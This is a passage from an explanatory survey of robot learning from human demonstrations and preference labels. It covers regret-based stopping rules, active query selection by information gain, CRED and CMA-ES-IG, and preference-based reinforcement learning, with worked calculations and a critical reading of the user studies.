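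The figure of 1.6 million also depends on the units. ε is an amount of total reward, which in this example can vary by as much as 20, so an ε of 0.1 is an error of half a percent. If we allow an error of ten percent, ε is 2 and the formula gives about 4,060 demonstrations, which is still far too many for anyone to provide.

### A rule for stopping

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the number fixed in advance with a test that the robot runs after every demonstration. By their definition, the robot has seen enough when the probability that its regret is at most ε, given the demonstrations so far, is at least α. They measure regret on a scale that does not depend on the units of the reward:

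normalised regret = (best policy's score − robot's score) / (best policy's score − random policy's score)

A value of 0 means the robot behaves as well as possible, and a value of 1 means it does no better than picking actions at random. The value exceeds 1 if the robot does worse than random.

After each demonstration the robot goes through these steps:

1. It updates its belief and draws a sample of reward functions from it, say 100.
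2. It takes the single most probable reward function and computes the best policy for it. This is the policy the robot would use if it stopped now.
3. For each of the 100 sampled reward functions, it computes the normalised regret of that policy, as if the sampled function were the true one.
4. It sorts the 100 regrets and picks a value near the top, such that at least 95% of the belief lies below it.
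5. If that value is at or below the threshold ε, it tells the person that it has seen enough. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

For a 95% quantile of 100 numbers we might expect the robot to pick the 95th smallest. But the 100 reward functions are only a sample, and if few bad ones happen to be in it, the 95th value will be too low. Each sampled regret has a probability α of falling below the true quantile, and the j-th smallest lies above the quantile if at most j − 1 of the N samples fall below it. The chance of that is

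sum over i from 0 to j − 1 of C(N, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. With N = 100 and α = 0.95, the 95th smallest value lies above the true quantile only 38% of the time. The 98th does so 88% of the time and the 99th 96% of the time, so a robot that wants 95% confidence in its estimate has to use the 99th. (A sentence in the paper that reads the index straight off the inverse of this formula would give the 98th, but the approximation in its algorithm gives the 99th.) With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret is not a safe enough estimate.

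We can apply the rule to the cup. The robot's policy is to go round the laptop, which has a normalised regret of 0 under the careful candidate and 2 under the hurried one. After one demonstration, about 12 of the 100 samples will be hurried, so the 99th smallest regret is 2 and the robot asks for another. After two, the belief in the hurried candidate is 1.8%, already below 5%. But the 99th value is 0 only if the sample contains at most one hurried candidate, and the chance of that is 46%. After three demonstrations, that chance is 97%. The robot therefore needs about one extra demonstration here to allow for sampling error, though it could mostly avoid this by drawing more samples.

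The rule also works for a robot that comes with a default behaviour, as most collaborative robots would. Here the robot estimates how much its learned policy improves on the default, takes a low quantile instead of a high one, and stops asking for demonstrations when this pessimistic estimate exceeds the improvement the person asked for.

### Tests with simulated demonstrators

Trinh and colleagues first tested the bound in 5 × 5 grids with four features. Each demonstration was one cell and the best move from it, which is much less than a demonstration of a whole handover. After five or six demonstrations, the bound on normalised regret was close to zero, and the true regret was below the bound in almost every grid.

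They then compared the rule with two simpler ones in four simulated worlds: a grid, a road with traffic, a lunar lander, and a task of steering smoothly round a pit of lava. One of the simpler rules stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets aside one in every few demonstrations and stops when the robot's policy matches all of them. Trinh and colleagues scored accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its regret is low enough and never before, and falls each time it stops too early or fails to stop.

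In the grid and on the road, the regret rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule, which does not learn from the demonstrations it sets aside. The rule that waits for an unchanging policy needed slightly fewer still, with a median difference of 12%, but it was much less accurate, as expected, since a policy also stops changing when the person keeps showing the same thing. In the two continuous worlds, where the robot can be in any position, the regret rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either other rule, but the difference in accuracy between it and the held-out rule was not statistically significant.

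Trinh and colleagues gave the robot either informative demonstrations or ambiguous ones, which repeated earlier moves or fit many different reward functions. The robot also requested more demonstrations before stopping when they were ambiguous.

The robot's judgement of whether it had seen enough stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations had been replaced with suboptimal ones. The rate of false stops, when the robot stops before it has seen enough, stayed below 5% only until about 20% had been replaced. The 20% limit is more relevant for a robot that will work beside someone, because a missed stop means the person gives one more demonstration, while a false stop leaves them with a robot that behaves wrongly.

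### Asking for demonstrations in chosen states

A person who does not know what the robot is unsure about may keep demonstrating what it already knows, so Brown and colleagues proposed letting the robot choose the situation. For every possible starting state, their robot estimates a high quantile of the regret its current policy would have from there, then asks what to do in the state with the highest estimate. It stops asking when that estimate falls below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues later added this method of choosing states to their own stopping rule, and in the grid and road tasks the robot needed about 13% fewer states with no loss of accuracy.

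Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in using regret to choose where to ask for a demonstration. The regret from a state may come from a decision the robot makes later, and then a demonstration at that state teaches it little. They instead had the robot ask for demonstrations in the states where it expected to learn most about which of its own actions are right, nearly right or wrong, giving more weight to states it visits often.

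In a 10 × 10 grid where the robot could start in only two cells, the new method brought the regret to zero within 50 single-move demonstrations and met a stopping condition like that of Trinh and colleagues (a regret of at most 0.1 with 90% probability). Asking in the riskiest state did clearly worse. When the robot could start anywhere in an 8 × 8 grid, the two methods did about equally well. A robot that always fetches things from the same shelf is closer to the robot with two starting cells.

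Bajgar and colleagues also show that a 2023 method, in which the robot asks about the situation where the person's next action is hardest to predict, can fail badly. In a grid with a cell that no move can leave, all moves from that cell are equally good, so the person's choice there never becomes predictable. The robot asked about that cell every time and learned nothing useful. Their own two methods both led to the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

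They also proved the first guarantee for a robot that chooses where to ask for demonstrations and learns from imperfect demonstrators. Until the stopping condition is met, there is always at least one state where a demonstration will give the robot some minimum amount of information. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually stop. Their upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations is even less practical than Abbeel and Ng's. For 25 states and four actions, with β = 4 and the same γ, δ and ε as before, it is about 700 billion single moves. In practice, the robot still has to run the test after each demonstration to find out how many it needs.

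### Eleven people teach the robot

Trinh and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university campus to give demonstrations through an online interface. Each person taught the robot in six rounds, using each of the three stopping rules once in the grid and once on the road, without knowing which rule was in use. In the grid, the researchers supplied the whole reward function. Participants saw a value for each colour of cell and had to guide the robot to the goal while avoiding cells with low values. On the road, participants set their own weights for the three lanes, collisions and driving on dirt. The regret rule used α = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.3. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot's policy matched what they had intended.

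| Stopping rule | States shown, grid | Rating, grid | States shown, road | Rating, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy unchanged | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Match with held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both worlds, but the differences in rating were not. With 11 participants, the study cannot show that people liked the result more.

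At the same threshold, the regret rule also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated demonstrators. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because people pick informative situations, whereas the simulated demonstrators picked states at random. If so, such simulations overestimate how many demonstrations a person will have to give.

On average, 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid and 8% on the road, both below the 20% at which false stops became common in simulation. The road figure is surprising because those participants departed from weights they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. Either they made mistakes or the weights did not quite express what they wanted, in which case the robot may have been right to ignore the written weights.

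Trinh and colleagues published the ratings of the final policies but not their regret, although they had a reward function for every round. The study therefore does not show how often the robot stopped too early with real people.

The threshold of 0.3 is also more lenient than it looks. It allows the robot to fall short of the best behaviour by 30% of the gap between random and best behaviour. For an arm next to a person, random behaviour would include hitting them, so the gap is very wide and 30% of it leaves room for a lot of unwelcome behaviour. The same threshold can be strict in a task where random moves do little harm.

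### When the robot is wrongly sure

The stopping rule works only if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is realistic. The quantile accounts for errors from drawing too few samples, but not for errors in the model that produced the belief. The rule also measures regret only in situations the robot has modelled, so a robot that has seen enough demonstrations for one kitchen may need more in another.

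Trinh and colleagues treat β, a measure of how reliable the demonstrator is, as known to the robot. If the robot assumes a β of 2 for someone whose β is really 1, then after three detours round the laptop it calculates a 0.2% probability that the person is in a hurry, when the correct figure is 4.7%. It will probably stop after three demonstrations, though it should ask for about six. Trinh and colleagues suggest a short calibration stage to estimate each demonstrator's reliability before teaching begins. Bajgar and colleagues, a year later, still treat β as known.

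As with preference labels, a single β also assumes equal attention to every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and lets it pass a laptop at varying distances. Standard methods treat this variation as evidence that the person does not care about the laptop. More such demonstrations would make the robot more confident of that, and the stopping rule would then lead it to tell the person that it has seen enough and to carry coffee close to the laptop.

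Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β. If the β for distance to the laptop is zero, every weight on that distance explains the demonstrations equally well, so they provide no evidence of how much the person cares about it. To find such features, the robot compares how much each one varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies when simulated robots pursue it and when they ignore it. The robot also uses a language model to predict from a description of the task which features are likely to matter, so that it does not ask about irrelevant ones. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks the person to pay attention to them in further demonstrations.

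In a user study with a physical Franka arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than when they got no guidance or only watched the robot move. But the method collects a set number of extra demonstrations and does not test whether they are enough. A natural next step would be to combine it with a regret test, so that the robot corrects its belief before deciding whether to stop.

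The methods so far also need a list of features from the start. Two recent systems are more flexible and could consider explanations of a person's behaviour that no engineer had listed. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a person wants from one to three demonstrations and represents it as a program. In one test, the robot had to work out that the largest triangular block belongs at the top right and all the other triangles at the bottom left. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the person's intent from examples of their behaviour, and it did about as well on two tasks with a Franka arm and unfamiliar objects as it did in simulation. With either system, the stopping rule would still cover only the explanations the robot had come up with, which may not include the person's real reason.

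Computing time is a more practical obstacle. To find out how well a candidate reward function explains a demonstration, the robot needs Q, which requires solving the whole planning problem under that candidate. After each demonstration, it does this for every weight change it considers while sampling and for every reward function in the final sample. That is easy in a grid with 25 cells, but an arm with seven joints, each divided into only ten positions, has ten million states before counting the person's position. Trinh and colleagues name the repeated sampling as a limitation, although they did run the rule in two continuous worlds. Choosing where to ask adds little computing time if the method is simple. In an 8 × 8 grid, Brown and colleagues needed 0.01 seconds to choose a run for the person to criticise, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method that learned more from each run.

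In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot avoids planning by choosing from a bank of 50,000 arm movements computed in advance. The regret test could also use such a bank, substituting the best movement in it for the best policy.

These obstacles may be why tests on physical robots are rare. Trinh and colleagues did not try their rule on one, and see doing so as a matter of building it into the robot's existing software. Brown and colleagues came closer with a robot that learned where a person wants things on a table. The robot scored each position by its distance from the objects already there, so planning meant only finding the best spot. This may be enough to make the test practical for preferences about where things go, but a handover also involves a path, a speed and a person who moves.

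Each extra demonstration takes physical effort, even if the robot knows exactly when to stop. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared the workload of 12 people who taught by guiding the robot's arm with that of 12 others who answered preference queries. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average for guiding the arm and 3.8 for answering queries. Overall workload was also lower with queries, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference could be due to chance.

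## How many preference labels are enough when the robot knows which features matter?

Comparing two trajectories is less tiring than guiding a robot's arm, but each preference label carries at most one bit of information. From that limit we can calculate the fewest labels that could be enough for a robot that already knows which features matter and only has to learn their weights.

### The smallest possible number

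Take a robot with three features: speed, distance from the person's body and the height at which it hands things over. If the three weights have a combined length of one, each set of weights is a point on the surface of a sphere, and the robot's error is the angle between the point it has learned and the true one. Suppose an angle of 10 degrees is close enough, which corresponds to an alignment of 0.985. All the points within 10 degrees of the truth then make up

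(1 − cos 10°) / 2 = 0.0076

or 0.76% of the sphere.

After the last question, the robot chooses one set of weights, which is close enough only for users whose true weights lie within 10 degrees of it. Each choice therefore covers a fraction 0.0076 of the possible weights, so the robot needs at least 1 / 0.0076, or 132, different choices to cover every possible user. Seven two-option questions allow only 2⁷ = 128 combinations of answers and eight allow 256, so the robot needs at least eight labels.

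This assumes that users never choose the trajectory they like less. If a fraction e of their answers is wrong, each answer carries at most

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

bits, which is 0.53 when 10% of the answers are wrong and 0.28 when 20% are. Telling 132 regions apart takes log₂ 132 = 7.04 bits, so the robot needs about 14 labels at an error rate of 10% and about 26 at 20%. The same calculation for other numbers of weights gives these minimums:

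| Weights | Regions to tell apart | Labels, no wrong answers | Labels, 10% wrong | Labels, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 132 | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| 4 | 892 | 10 | 19 | 36 |
| 5 | 5,807 | 13 | 24 | 45 |
| 6 | 36,904 | 16 | 29 | 55 |
| 16 | 2.5 trillion | 42 | 78 | 149 |

Each extra weight multiplies the number of regions by six or seven but adds only about 2.7 bits. Those bits take about three more labels if the user makes no mistakes, five if 10% of the answers are wrong and ten if 20% are. With three weights, accepting an error of 20 degrees in the weights lowers the minimum from eight labels to six if the user makes no mistakes. Some tasks can tolerate larger errors. In the simulated driving test by Wilde and colleagues, the robot drove as well as possible even when its weights were about 31 degrees off.

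Real queries require more labels than these minimums. For any two trajectories, the weights under which a user would like both equally form a circle that cuts the sphere in half, and the label tells the robot which half contains the user's weights. Eight such circles cut the sphere into at most 58 regions, and it takes 12 to make more than 132. So a robot that chooses all its questions beforehand needs at least 12 error-free labels. It can use fewer only by choosing each question based on the answers so far, which is called active query selection.

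Even when the robot knows which features matter, its questions get harder to answer as it learns. Once it has narrowed the weights to within 10 degrees of its best guess, a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly is a close call whichever candidate is right. If the two trajectories are one unit apart in their features, their values to the user differ by at most sin 10° ≈ 0.17. Even a fairly reliable user, with a β of 5, would then answer correctly at most 70% of the time. The robot can also show only trajectories it can perform, so the ideal question may not exist.

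Palan and colleagues start from demonstrations, which leaves less for the labels to settle.

### Choosing questions by the belief they remove

After each answer, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The volume an answer removes is the drop in total probability before the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had the robot choose the query that removes the most volume and construct the trajectories for each query instead of picking them from a fixed list. In a simulated driving task, the robot learned faster this way than with queries chosen without using earlier answers or taken from a list.

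The robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so it calculates the volume each answer would remove and scores the query by the smaller of the two. For example, suppose the robot believes equally in the cautious and hurried candidates from before, β is 5, and the user must choose between handover A (quick and close) and handover B (slower, with more room). Averaged over the two candidates, the probability that the user picks A is 0.51 and B is 0.49. An answer of A would remove 0.49 of the belief and an answer of B would remove 0.51, so the query scores 0.49.

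Now suppose the robot shows handover A twice. Under every candidate, each answer has a probability of one half, so either answer removes exactly 0.50, and this useless query scores higher than the useful one. No query on two trajectories can do better, because the amounts removed by the two answers always add up to one. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query made of identical trajectories is always an optimal solution to the volume-removal problem, however many trajectories it contains.

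The method had still worked in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best query usually gets stuck at a query that is better only than similar ones, and that these queries can be informative. But the search also produces many nearly identical pairs, like the question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

### Choosing questions by the information they give

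Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidates

A good query has an answer that the robot can't predict but the user would give without hesitation. For handovers A and B, the robot's uncertainty is almost exactly 1 bit and the user's is 0.50 bits, so the gain is 0.50 bits. For two copies of handover A, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Calculating the gain takes no more computing than volume removal.

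Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally infeasible in general, so the robot chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the robot chooses from a finite set of questions, and we ignore sampling errors, asking three times as many questions this way as in the best sequence gives at least 95% of that sequence's information. This guarantee is relative to the best sequence, so it doesn't establish how many questions are enough.

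In all four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users each, information gain brought the learned weights closer to the true ones with fewer queries than volume removal. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. The difference was largest in the early queries.

When Bıyık and colleagues added the option of answering "about equal", wrong answers under information gain fell to between 1.1 and 1.7, and the robot learned even faster. That answer tells the robot that the user's weights are close to the dividing circle. A query with three possible answers can also carry up to 1.58 bits.

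In the user studies, 15 people taught a simulated car and a simulated machine that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people taught a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base. For each task, participants answered 15 queries chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in random order. They found the information-gain queries significantly easier to answer in all three tasks. For the car and the tossing machine, participants also compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one learned from information-gain queries.

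This shows that 15 well-chosen labels are better than 15 badly chosen ones, but not that 15 are enough, since participants only said which of the two final trajectories was better and might have found both poor. Both simulated tasks had four features, for which the counting argument gives a minimum of 19 labels if 10% of the answers are wrong.

Generating queries in batches shortens the wait for each one, but the robot learns less from them because it can't use one answer to choose the next question in the same batch. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a post by Stanford's ILIAD robotics laboratory, reports that choosing each query by volume removal took 79 to 189 seconds on five simulated tasks. When the robot generated ten queries at once, the average fell to between 4 and 6 seconds per query.

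Batches also tend to contain near-duplicates. Choosing the ten queries with the highest individual scores gave the worst results of the four methods the laboratory tried. The best method started with a larger set of good queries, then repeatedly found the two most similar and discarded the less informative one. Bıyık and colleagues avoided the wait in their 2019 simulations by generating 500,000 random queries in advance and searching only among those.

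### When another question costs more than it tells

Under the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, the robot stops asking questions when the cost of each remaining one exceeds the information it is expected to provide. The robot doesn't need to plan further ahead, because an answer can only make later questions less informative on average. So if no single question is worth its cost now, no series of questions will be worth its total cost.

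In the example of the two handovers, suppose the rule stops the robot when another question is expected to give less than 0.1 bit of information. For a user with a β of 5, the first question about A and B is expected to give 0.50 bits. If the user picks B, asking again is expected to give 0.20 bits, and after a second B, only 0.03. The robot therefore stops after two answers, with almost 99% belief in the cautious weights.

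For a user with a β of 1, the same question would provide only 0.03 bits of information even at the start, so the robot never asks it and learns nothing about what this user wants. Because the rule weighs information against effort, it can stop the questions to an unreliable user long before the robot has learned enough. Under the regret test by Trinh and colleagues, the robot would instead keep asking until its behaviour was probably good enough, however long that took.

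The result also depends on how the designer sets the cost. Bıyık and colleagues set it using 100 simulated users with known weights. For each user, they found the point where the alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row, and chose the cost that would have made the robot stop there. With the average of these costs, the robot stopped at nearly the best moment for 100 new simulated users. A designer who sets the cost this way for real people has to assume that they answer like the simulated ones.

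### Changing the surroundings

A robot that selects queries by information gain can choose only from the queries it can produce, and its surroundings limit those. For example, if every route to the customer in a neighbourhood is paved, a delivery robot can ask the user to compare a short route with a long one, but no comparison there will show whether the user would accept a shortcut over grass.

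The method in *CRED* addresses this by changing the surroundings in simulation. To construct a query, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It proposes an environment, such as a new arrangement of objects on a table or new surfaces for the streets.
2. It draws many sets of weights from its current belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other.
3. For each of these, it computes the best trajectory in the proposed environment, as if those weights were the user's.
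4. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
5. It uses the result to propose a more promising environment, and after a set number of rounds it shows the user the best pair it has found.

Each trajectory is the best one for some plausible user, so the two options usually represent a real difference in taste. A randomly generated pair may instead show two movements that nobody would want.

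The researchers tested the method with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a grid of feature values, where 1 is perfect. In a lunar-landing game with two features, the correlation passed 0.95 within four queries. When an arm had to carry coffee across a cluttered table, passing 0.95 took ten queries. The paper reports about 16 queries for a delivery robot choosing streets, but the final correlation was 0.906, so 16 can't be the number needed to pass 0.95. Removing either the changes of environment or the hypothetical weights made the robot slower to learn or less accurate in every task.

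Random trajectories in random environments did about as well as CRED in the navigation task. These trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of feature values, but people found them harder to compare.

In the user study, 25 people from a university campus answered six queries for each of two tasks, a tabletop task with four features and a navigation task with five. The study compared CRED with random trajectories in random environments, and with a method that builds queries around the robot's current best guess. The table shows the median correlation for each method, with the range for the middle half of participants in brackets.

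| Task | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.97 (0.01 wide) | 0.75 (0.08 wide) | 0.51 (0.88 wide) |
| Navigation | 0.78 (0.25 wide) | 0.57 (0.21 wide) | 0.38 (0.59 wide) |

Participants also reported less mental work with CRED and found its queries easier to answer. But they were following instructions, not expressing their own preferences. The researchers told them to avoid carrying things over electronics in the tabletop task and to avoid asphalt in the navigation task, and mentioned that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers then compared what the robot learned with weights they had written to match these instructions.

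That explains how six labels could be enough on the tabletop. Six correct labels can bring a robot within 10 degrees of the true weights for at most 7% of all possible sets of four weights. But all 25 participants had the same simple preference, with weights of −2.0 on electronics, −1.0 on path length, and −0.1 on each of the other two features. CRED may find this preference quickly and need more labels for others. The correlation may also be an easier standard to meet than the angle, since it depends on how widely each feature varies over the grid.

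In the tabletop task, the weights learned for a few participants were far from the assigned ones, both with CRED and with random trajectories. The two methods did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy in this task, despite the gap between their medians. The researchers suggest that the outliers may not have followed the instructions. If so, they may have answered according to their own taste, and the robot may have correctly learned what they wanted. The study can't distinguish this from a failure of the method, and a median of 0.97 doesn't show that there were outliers.

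### Users also judge the teaching

Dennler and colleagues wanted the robot's queries to show better trajectories as the user taught it, which doesn't happen when the robot chooses the trajectories by information gain.

CMA-ES-IG builds on an existing search method called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In CMA-ES, the robot keeps a cloud of candidate trajectories, described by its centre and its spread in each direction. It draws a few trajectories from the cloud, asks the user to rank them, then moves the centre towards the favourites and stretches the cloud in the direction that has led to improvement. The trajectories get better over time, but most come from near the centre, so they look alike and users find them hard to rank. In CMA-ES-IG, the robot instead draws many trajectories from the cloud, sorts them into one group per option, and shows the user the trajectory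 at the centre of each group.

Users rank three trajectories at a time, and the robot treats each ranking as two choices, first the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. Three trajectories can be ranked in six orders, so a ranking carries up to 2.58 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a label on a pair. At that rate, learning four weights takes at least four error-free rankings, and learning six takes at least six.

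Dennler and colleagues simulated 100 users who each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The researchers averaged the alignment over all 30 rankings, which favours methods that learn early.

| Features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. It also took longer to compute as the number of features grew, reaching about six seconds per query with 32 features, compared with 0.005 seconds for CMA-ES-IG. For every number of features, the trajectories shown had much higher rewards with CMA-ES-IG than with information gain, where the average reward stayed near zero.

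Dennler and colleagues then asked 14 people to teach two robots. A JACO arm handed over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made gestures to express happiness, sadness and anger. Each person used all three methods with both robots. The paper doesn't give the number of rankings. Each trial lasted five minutes, according to an earlier account of the study, *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024). A handover took nine seconds, so someone who watched all three options in full before each ranking could have completed at most 11 rankings. For the five-second gestures, the limit would be 20.

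On a scale from 0 to 8, participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them at 5.18 for CMA-ES-IG, 4.69 for CMA-ES and 4.48 for information gain. They found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. When they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

The handover task had four features and the gesture task six. Information gain did best in simulations with that many features, yet people liked it least. Users apparently judge the teaching as well as its result, and want to see the robot improve while they teach it. The study didn't measure how well each robot had learned what its user wanted, so we can't tell from the ratings how accurate each method was. Information gain may have learned more accurately without users noticing. Real preferences may also fit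 the weighted sum less well than simulated ones do, which would hurt a method that relies entirely on the learned weights.

A robot can let people see its progress by occasionally showing its current best trajectory, even though it may learn little from doing so. Participants in this study could press a button to see that trajectory under any of the three methods, and they still preferred the method whose queries improved.

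### The numbers side by side

| Study and task | Features | Queries answered | Users | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, simulated car and tossing machine | 4 each | 15 per method | 15 people | Choice between final trajectories | People preferred information gain to volume removal |
| Bıyık and colleagues, Fetch robot | 3 | 15 per method | 12 people | Rated ease of answering | Information gain easier |
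| *CRED*, lunar landing | 2 | 4 | 10 simulated | Correlation with true reward | Above 0.95 |
| *CRED*, tabletop | 4 | 6 | 25 people | Correlation with assigned reward | Median 0.97, a few outliers |
| *CRED*, navigation | 5 | 6 | 25 people | Correlation with assigned reward | Median 0.78 |
| Dennler and colleagues, simulation | 16 | 30 rankings of four | 100 simulated | Alignment, averaged over the rankings | 0.72 with CMA-ES-IG |
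| Dennler and colleagues, handovers and gestures | 4 and 6 | Rankings of three for five minutes | 14 people | Ratings of the teaching | People preferred CMA-ES-IG |

In every study with people, the researchers set the number of queries or the teaching time in advance, rather than asking until the robot's behaviour was good enough for each participant and then counting the labels. The figures of 15 and six queries are therefore what the researchers thought participants would put up with, and the evidence on how many labels the robot needs comes from simulated users.

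### Who chose the features?

All of these numbers depend on a list of features that the researchers supplied, and someone who buys a robot may care about something that isn't on it. Even the listed features can be too narrow. The simulated car used by Bıyık and colleagues had one feature for speed, the average of (speed − 1)². A negative weight makes the car drive close to a speed of 1, and a positive weight makes it avoid that speed in both directions. If a user wants the car to go at 1.2, the robot can't represent that preference, however many queries the user answers.

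The studies also steered participants towards the listed features. Before the queries, Bıyık and colleagues described the features in plain language and asked each participant to rank them, so that the answers would be more consistent. This is a sensible way to reduce noise when comparing two methods, but it also means that participants had the researchers' features in mind when they answered and were less likely to choose a trajectory for some other reason. A user at home who gets no such briefing will probably give answers that fit the features less well, so the robot will need more answers.

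A person's answers can also mislead the robot when they depend on something that no feature describes. For example, someone may dislike a handover because the arm's elbow blocks their view. If no feature describes the elbow, their answers will look partly random. The robot may attribute this to carelessness, or it may attribute the dislike to a listed feature that varies with the elbow's position, such as height. More labels of the same kind would then make it more confident in the wrong weight.

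A designer can respond by making the list of features longer, but by the counting argument, each added feature raises the minimum by about five labels at a 10% error rate. Adding ten features that might matter to some users therefore raises it by about 50 labels for every user. Most users will care about only a few of those features, but the robot doesn't know which.

One way to reduce the number of preference labels a robot needs is to ask people about features directly. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the robot asked people which trajectory they preferred and also asked them about the features, then treated both answers as evidence about the feature weights. It learned faster than with comparisons alone, both in simulation and in a laboratory study of driving styles. But people can only answer such questions about features that have names they understand.

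Dennler and colleagues trained a neural network to compress 1,000 sample handovers into four numbers each, and used those numbers as the features instead of writing a list. The designer doesn't have to guess what users care about, but the network keeps whatever varies most among the samples, so it may leave out a small difference that matters to people, such as a slight tilt of the cup. The samples also have to contain the behaviour that a user wants, and Dennler and colleagues point out that varied sets of good trajectories are difficult and costly to collect.

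## How many labels are needed when the robot must learn which features matter?

If nobody can list the features beforehand, the robot can learn the whole reward function from labels, including what to measure. A neural network replaces the weighted sum. It takes in the state of the scene and the robot's action at one moment, such as the positions of the gripper and the cup and the arm's next movement, and outputs a score for that moment. Nobody tells the network that distance from the person's body matters, so it has to learn that from the user's answers.

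### Learning the reward and the behaviour together

Christiano and colleagues set out the standard procedure, preference-based reinforcement learning, in 2017, and most later methods build on it. The user compares segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory, often 25 or 50 steps of a 500-step run. The robot starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward network and repeats four steps:

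1. The robot acts under its current policy and stores what happens.
2. The computer picks pairs of stored segments, and the user says which segment of each pair is better.
3. The computer fits the reward network to all the labels so far.
4. The robot practises by reinforcement learning: it tries actions, receives the network's score for each, and adjusts its policy towards higher totals.

By the next round the robot behaves differently, so the user can compare segments of a kind that did not exist before.

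Step 3 fits the network using the same choice model as before, with the network's scores added up over each segment. If the scores total 1.2 for segment A and 0.2 for segment B, the model predicts a 73% chance that the user chooses A. The penalty on the network is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the user chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the user chooses B. The computer adjusts the network to make the total penalty over all labels as small as it can.

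### Why a network takes so many labels

A robot with four known features has four weights to learn. The reward networks in this line of work typically have three layers of 256 units, which gives them about 140,000 parameters when the input is 39 measurements of the scene. The labels don't have to determine all of these parameters, because many combinations of values give nearly the same scores. But each label provides at most one bit of information, and the network can represent far more reward functions than a weighted sum of four features can.

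A robot that starts from scratch also needs labels to learn the basic task, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*. In a task with several stages, the user can't teach the later stages until the robot has learned the earlier ones. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of moving a block, where a user can only judge where the robot puts the block once the robot has learned to grasp it.

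### From thousands of labels to dozens

According to Hejna and Sadigh, methods of this kind needed thousands to tens of thousands of labels. Simulated users supplied nearly all of them. Lee, Smith and Abbeel designed PEBBLE, published in 2021, to need fewer. It rescores the robot's stored experience whenever the reward network changes, so that earlier practice stays useful, and it requests labels for pairs on which several copies of the network disagree. It still used up to 50,000 labels for some tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. At ten seconds a label, that would take one person about 139 hours.

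Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of labels needed by first training the reward network on earlier tasks. A reward for opening a door has much in common with rewards for opening windows and drawers, so the network does not have to learn each one from scratch. They use model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for good starting values for the network. For each earlier task, the computer adjusts the network slightly using labels from that task, then checks how well the adjusted network predicts the user's choices in it. It then shifts the starting values to improve these predictions across all the earlier tasks. The resulting network may not be accurate on any task at first, but for many tasks a few labels can make it accurate.

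When the robot starts a new task, the user answers a few queries and the computer adjusts the network from its starting values in up to 40 steps. After each new batch of answers, the computer resets the network to those starting values and adapts it again to all the labels collected so far. Resetting matters because the labels change in character as the robot improves. When Hejna and Sadigh kept training the same network without resetting it, the results were worse, though generally still better than PEBBLE's.

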